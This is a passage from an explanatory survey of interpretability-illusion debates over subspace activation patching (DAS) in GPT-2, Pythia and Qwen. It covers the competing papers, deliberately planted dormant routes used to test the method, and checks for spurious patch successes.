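| The dormant number | −1 | 0 | −1 | Austria |
| Both numbers (the whole vector) | 1 | 0 | −1 | Austria |
| The diagonal direction | 0 | 1 | +1 | France |

A swap along the diagonal changes both numbers equally so that their sum matches the source. The sum is −1 for Vienna and +1 for Paris, so the swap adds 1 to each number. The dormant number is now 1, a value that no prompt gives it, and the answer changes. Copying both numbers from the Paris run leaves the answer unchanged.

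In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) constructed a network that works this way and called the effect an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in MLP blocks, which have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each block turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. The activations for Vienna and Paris can still differ along these directions. DAS searches for any direction that changes the answer, so it can easily combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

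They test for the illusion by removing the disconnected part of the direction and swapping activations along what remains. If the effect survives, that is evidence against the illusion. If it mostly disappears, the patch relied on a part of the activations that the model doesn't use.

### Name prediction and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues first looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as one where Anna and Tom go out and Tom gives a book to someone. The base and source prompts differed only in which name came first. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal to the name movers which of the two positions to attend to, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little.

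They trained one DAS direction on that block's hidden activations at the final prompt token, and another on the residual stream after the same layer. A successful swap gives "Tom" the higher logit. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference between the names, as a percentage of its original size. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
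|---|---|---|
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(Later components between them read every direction of the residual stream. For the last row, "disconnected" therefore means whatever the queries of the three main name movers ignore.)

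Patching one direction in the MLP block had a far larger effect than patching all of the block's activations, and most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. Removing the disconnected part from the residual-stream direction made little difference. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test used new names, objects and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned.

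They recommend running DAS on the residual stream because every update to a position has to pass through it. Most of the experiments on entities do this. Even then, later tokens can still attend directly to the rest of a name.

The factual recall experiment used GPT-2 XL and pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction in the MLP activations at the last entity token was trained so that patching along it would change "Paris" to "Rome". The patch changed the answer, but the effect disappeared without the part of the direction that is disconnected from the MLP's output. Replacing all of the MLP's activations at that token barely changed the logits.

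This suggests an explanation for a puzzle about fact editing. A ROME edit adds a matrix abᵀ to an MLP block's second matrix, W. The edit and a swap along a direction v change the block's output in similar ways:

change from the edit = (bᵀx) a

change from the swap = (vᵀx_source − vᵀx) Wv

Here x is the block's hidden activation on the base prompt. Each formula adds a fixed vector, scaled by the activation's component along one direction. Makelov and colleagues set the source activation to zero, let v have any length, and found interventions that closely matched ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of the 48-layer model. When they removed the disconnected part, these interventions had rewrite scores below 0.001.

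An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant route in a layer that has nothing to do with the fact. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could rewrite facts at layers where causal tracing had found little sign of them. The edit itself is fine, since editing is meant to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

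Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, accept the algebra and agree that such directions will be common in MLP blocks, but they object to the word "illusion". They regard these directions as a normal feature of distributed representations. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and they see no reason why this variation should avoid the directions that the next matrix maps to zero. They argue that a good direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, and that a test that removes that part could reject good explanations.

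They say that ordinary activation patches show the same effect. Their example patches a single hidden unit in the illusion paper's network, which turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the middle number plus the last. The last number plainly carries the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying the last number from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives an output of 5, but swapping along the remainder gives only 1.8. A patch that everyone considers sound would therefore count as an illusion under the proposed test.

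The 1.8 comes from using a remainder shorter than a unit vector, but a subspace swap requires unit length. Once rescaled, the remainder gives 5, so the sound direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden vector, and both remainders point along it. The example therefore shows that the test doesn't separate sound directions from misleading ones when the site contains every route from input to output, not that it rejects sound directions.

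Wu and colleagues also point out that one network can fit several descriptions. For example, a network that computes x − x + x copies its input, but there are two ways to describe how it does so. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their small network, where rotating the hidden vector turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. They answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix an MLP block's activations with the residual stream. They think heads and MLP blocks do different enough work that a description mixing them would be worse.

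The reply is more convincing on the experiments. In the fact experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for any other fact. The objection is fair, but in making it they also concede that a completely successful swap can be uninformative.

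They also read the 4.2% in the name experiment as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these prompts right. They distrust the logit measure because it would count a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a fall of about 50%. But GPT-2 small started far from even odds, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

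When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got nearly the same accuracies, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations. They also searched the attention heads of layer 8. Each head alone gave about 0%, but a direction in the attention block's combined output gave 48%. The information was spread over several heads, so searching one head at a time would have missed it.

### What the two sides dispute

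Both sides agree that the diagonal swap changes the answer, but they disagree about whether that is evidence of how the model works on ordinary prompts. They may disagree less now, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the illusion paper.

Comparing the swap with a whole-vector patch doesn't show whether the model uses the MLP block. The block might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel. Replacing the whole vector would change both signals, but they would still cancel, so the answer would stay the same, just as it would if the block did nothing. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, partly because the same directions appear in a block with random weights, and partly because every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair of signals.

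A better control is to look for ordinary prompts that produce the patched state. In the two-number example, these are prompts where the dormant number is 1. If such prompts exist and the model uses the number to answer them, the swap has exposed a mechanism the model already uses. If a broad search finds none, the swap has probably created a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise have. Training each direction on many facts and testing it on new ones would address the separate worry about overfitting.

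### Patches that leave the normal range

Even a swap between two real prompts can produce an activation that no prompt would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough pairs, the same thing happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

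They then measured the shift for three common methods: DAS, sparse autoencoders, and adding average differences between groups of prompts. All three moved the activations further from their usual distribution than ordinary variation would. The test of average differences repeated Feng and Steinhardt's tag experiment, so even the swaps that cleanly exchanged people's capitals moved the activations outside their usual range.

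This doesn't make those results wrong. If the unusual part of an activation has no effect on later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about what the site contributes. The shift matters when it activates a pathway that normal activations never use. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changes the decision only because it activates a hidden unit that no real input of either class activates. An unusual activation can also seem harmless on the tested prompts but change the answer in another context.

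To reduce this shift, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they average real activations that have the values the swap should produce, and penalise the distance between the patched vector and that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, subspaces trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But Grant and colleagues stress that a hidden route may still be active even when the shift is smaller.

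### Hidden routes planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden routes in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit activates only above a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches, so adding it doesn't change the models' answers to those prompts. Switching the planted units off after a patch shows how much the patch depended on them.

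The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models and counted the successes in which planted routes supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. The ranges cover three ways of building the routes:

| Model | Pronoun task | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
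| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS thus often selected the planted route over the model's own mechanism. This mostly did not happen in GPT-2 on verb agreement, where the model's normal signal is strong.

On the pronoun task, trying to catch these patches by measuring how unusual the patched vector is worked worse than guessing. Two standard distance measures gave a misleading success a higher score than a genuine one only 21–46% of the time. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted route lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the vector change the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

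Looking at later layers worked better. Their detector reruns the patched model while holding each later MLP neuron at the final token within its usual range for that answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It ranked misleading successes above genuine ones 82–100% of the time for the same three kinds of route. Liu and Chen acknowledge that these are easy cases, because each planted route drives individual neurons outside their usual range, which is what the detector is designed to catch. They also planted routes that spread over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unusual. The detector's score fell to 39–70% in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better on most tasks, but it was no better than guessing on pronouns in Qwen.

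They tried a remedy only in GPT-2, adding a term to the DAS loss that penalizes unusual activity in later MLP blocks. On the pronoun task, DAS's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that relied on planted routes fell from nearly all to under 5%. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, however, 92–100% of its remaining successes went through planted routes despite the penalty.

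The results for unaltered models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful whole-vector, average-difference and DAS patches relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS couldn't use its usual direction or the site's leading PCA direction. On verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successful patches looked suspicious, all at the final prompt token.

This is only partly reassuring. The same check caught 80–94% of misleading successes through the easy planted routes, but at most 2.6% of those through the spread-out ones. It also examines only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a patch at "nna" that activates an unusual route through attention. Neither task involves recalling facts about entities.

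### When the map can take any shape

DAS can only rotate an activation vector before it swaps coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their method passes the vector through any reversible function, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and then applies the function's inverse.

They prove that a suitable function then exists for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

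- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, if the vector at a layer identifies the whole input, a complicated enough function can act as a lookup table. It can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and then supply a vector that makes the network output it, so the swap succeeds whether or not the network uses anything like the algorithm.

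The proof doesn't show that training can find such a function, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. They used a task from the original DAS paper, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't. A rotation worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but a trained non-linear function was almost perfectly accurate in every layer. Its accuracy therefore couldn't show where the network computes the intermediate step. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex function reached over 80% accuracy.

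They also tried the task with two names on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm finds which name is repeated, then answers with the other. The two smallest models never learn the task. Non-linear functions could still align the algorithm with them, and did so perfectly when the models' weights were random. In the largest model, an eight-layer function aligned the algorithm with near-perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only begins to learn the task at around step 3,000. These results go beyond the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task.

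Rotations followed the model's actual ability more closely, which seems a good reason to prefer them. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The dilemma in their title is that a rotation may miss a concept the model represents non-linearly, while an unrestricted function may find one that isn't there. The same concern applies, though less strongly, to the non-linear training that raised scores on RAVEL's cities.

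In the experiments above, the same names could appear in training and testing. The paper's appendix describes a test that used different names for the two. Even complex functions then no longer worked on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, the non-linear function still worked perfectly and the rotation worked reasonably well. Much of the success on random models therefore seems to have come from memorising names.

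Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from philosophy in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Early accounts of what it means for a physical system to compute were so permissive that critics could show they were trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that looser rules for mapping activations to concepts may admit too many claims about representation, and they argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which mappings should count.

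### Four checks on a successful patch

Suppose patching a trained subspace at "nna" makes the model place Vienna in France. The simplest check is to replace the whole vector at the same site and compare how often the answer becomes "France". If the subspace works and the whole vector doesn't, the success may depend on a dormant route. A modest advantage for the subspace is not a concern, because the whole vector also carries other differences between the prompts. In GPT-2's residual stream, for example, the sound direction scored 140.7% and the whole vector 123.6%. A gap as wide as the one Tanyel and Ayvaz found at the verb of a movie review needs explaining.

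To test the method itself, the experimenter can train the same kind of subspace, with the same data and number of steps, on a copy of the model with random weights or on a small model that hasn't learned which countries cities are in. If the swaps succeed there too, the method can produce the result even when the model hasn't learned these facts. When the site is an MLP block, randomizing only that block's weights serves the same purpose. This control matters most for flexible methods such as HyperDAS, which already needs a mask to stop its hypernetwork from taking a shortcut.

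Testing on cities absent from training reveals memorised answers, as it did in Sutter and colleagues' random model, but it won't reveal a dormant route that works for every city. For example, the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP block passed a test on new names and templates.

The last check is to ask about other attributes. After the swap, the model should still complete "People in Vienna speak" with "German", which RAVEL's Iso score measures. A patch that turns Vienna into Paris fails this test, but one that only raises the logit of "France" could pass. The experimenter should therefore also ask something that depends on the country without naming it, such as which city is the capital of the country Vienna is in. If the model now represents Vienna as being in France, it should answer "Paris".
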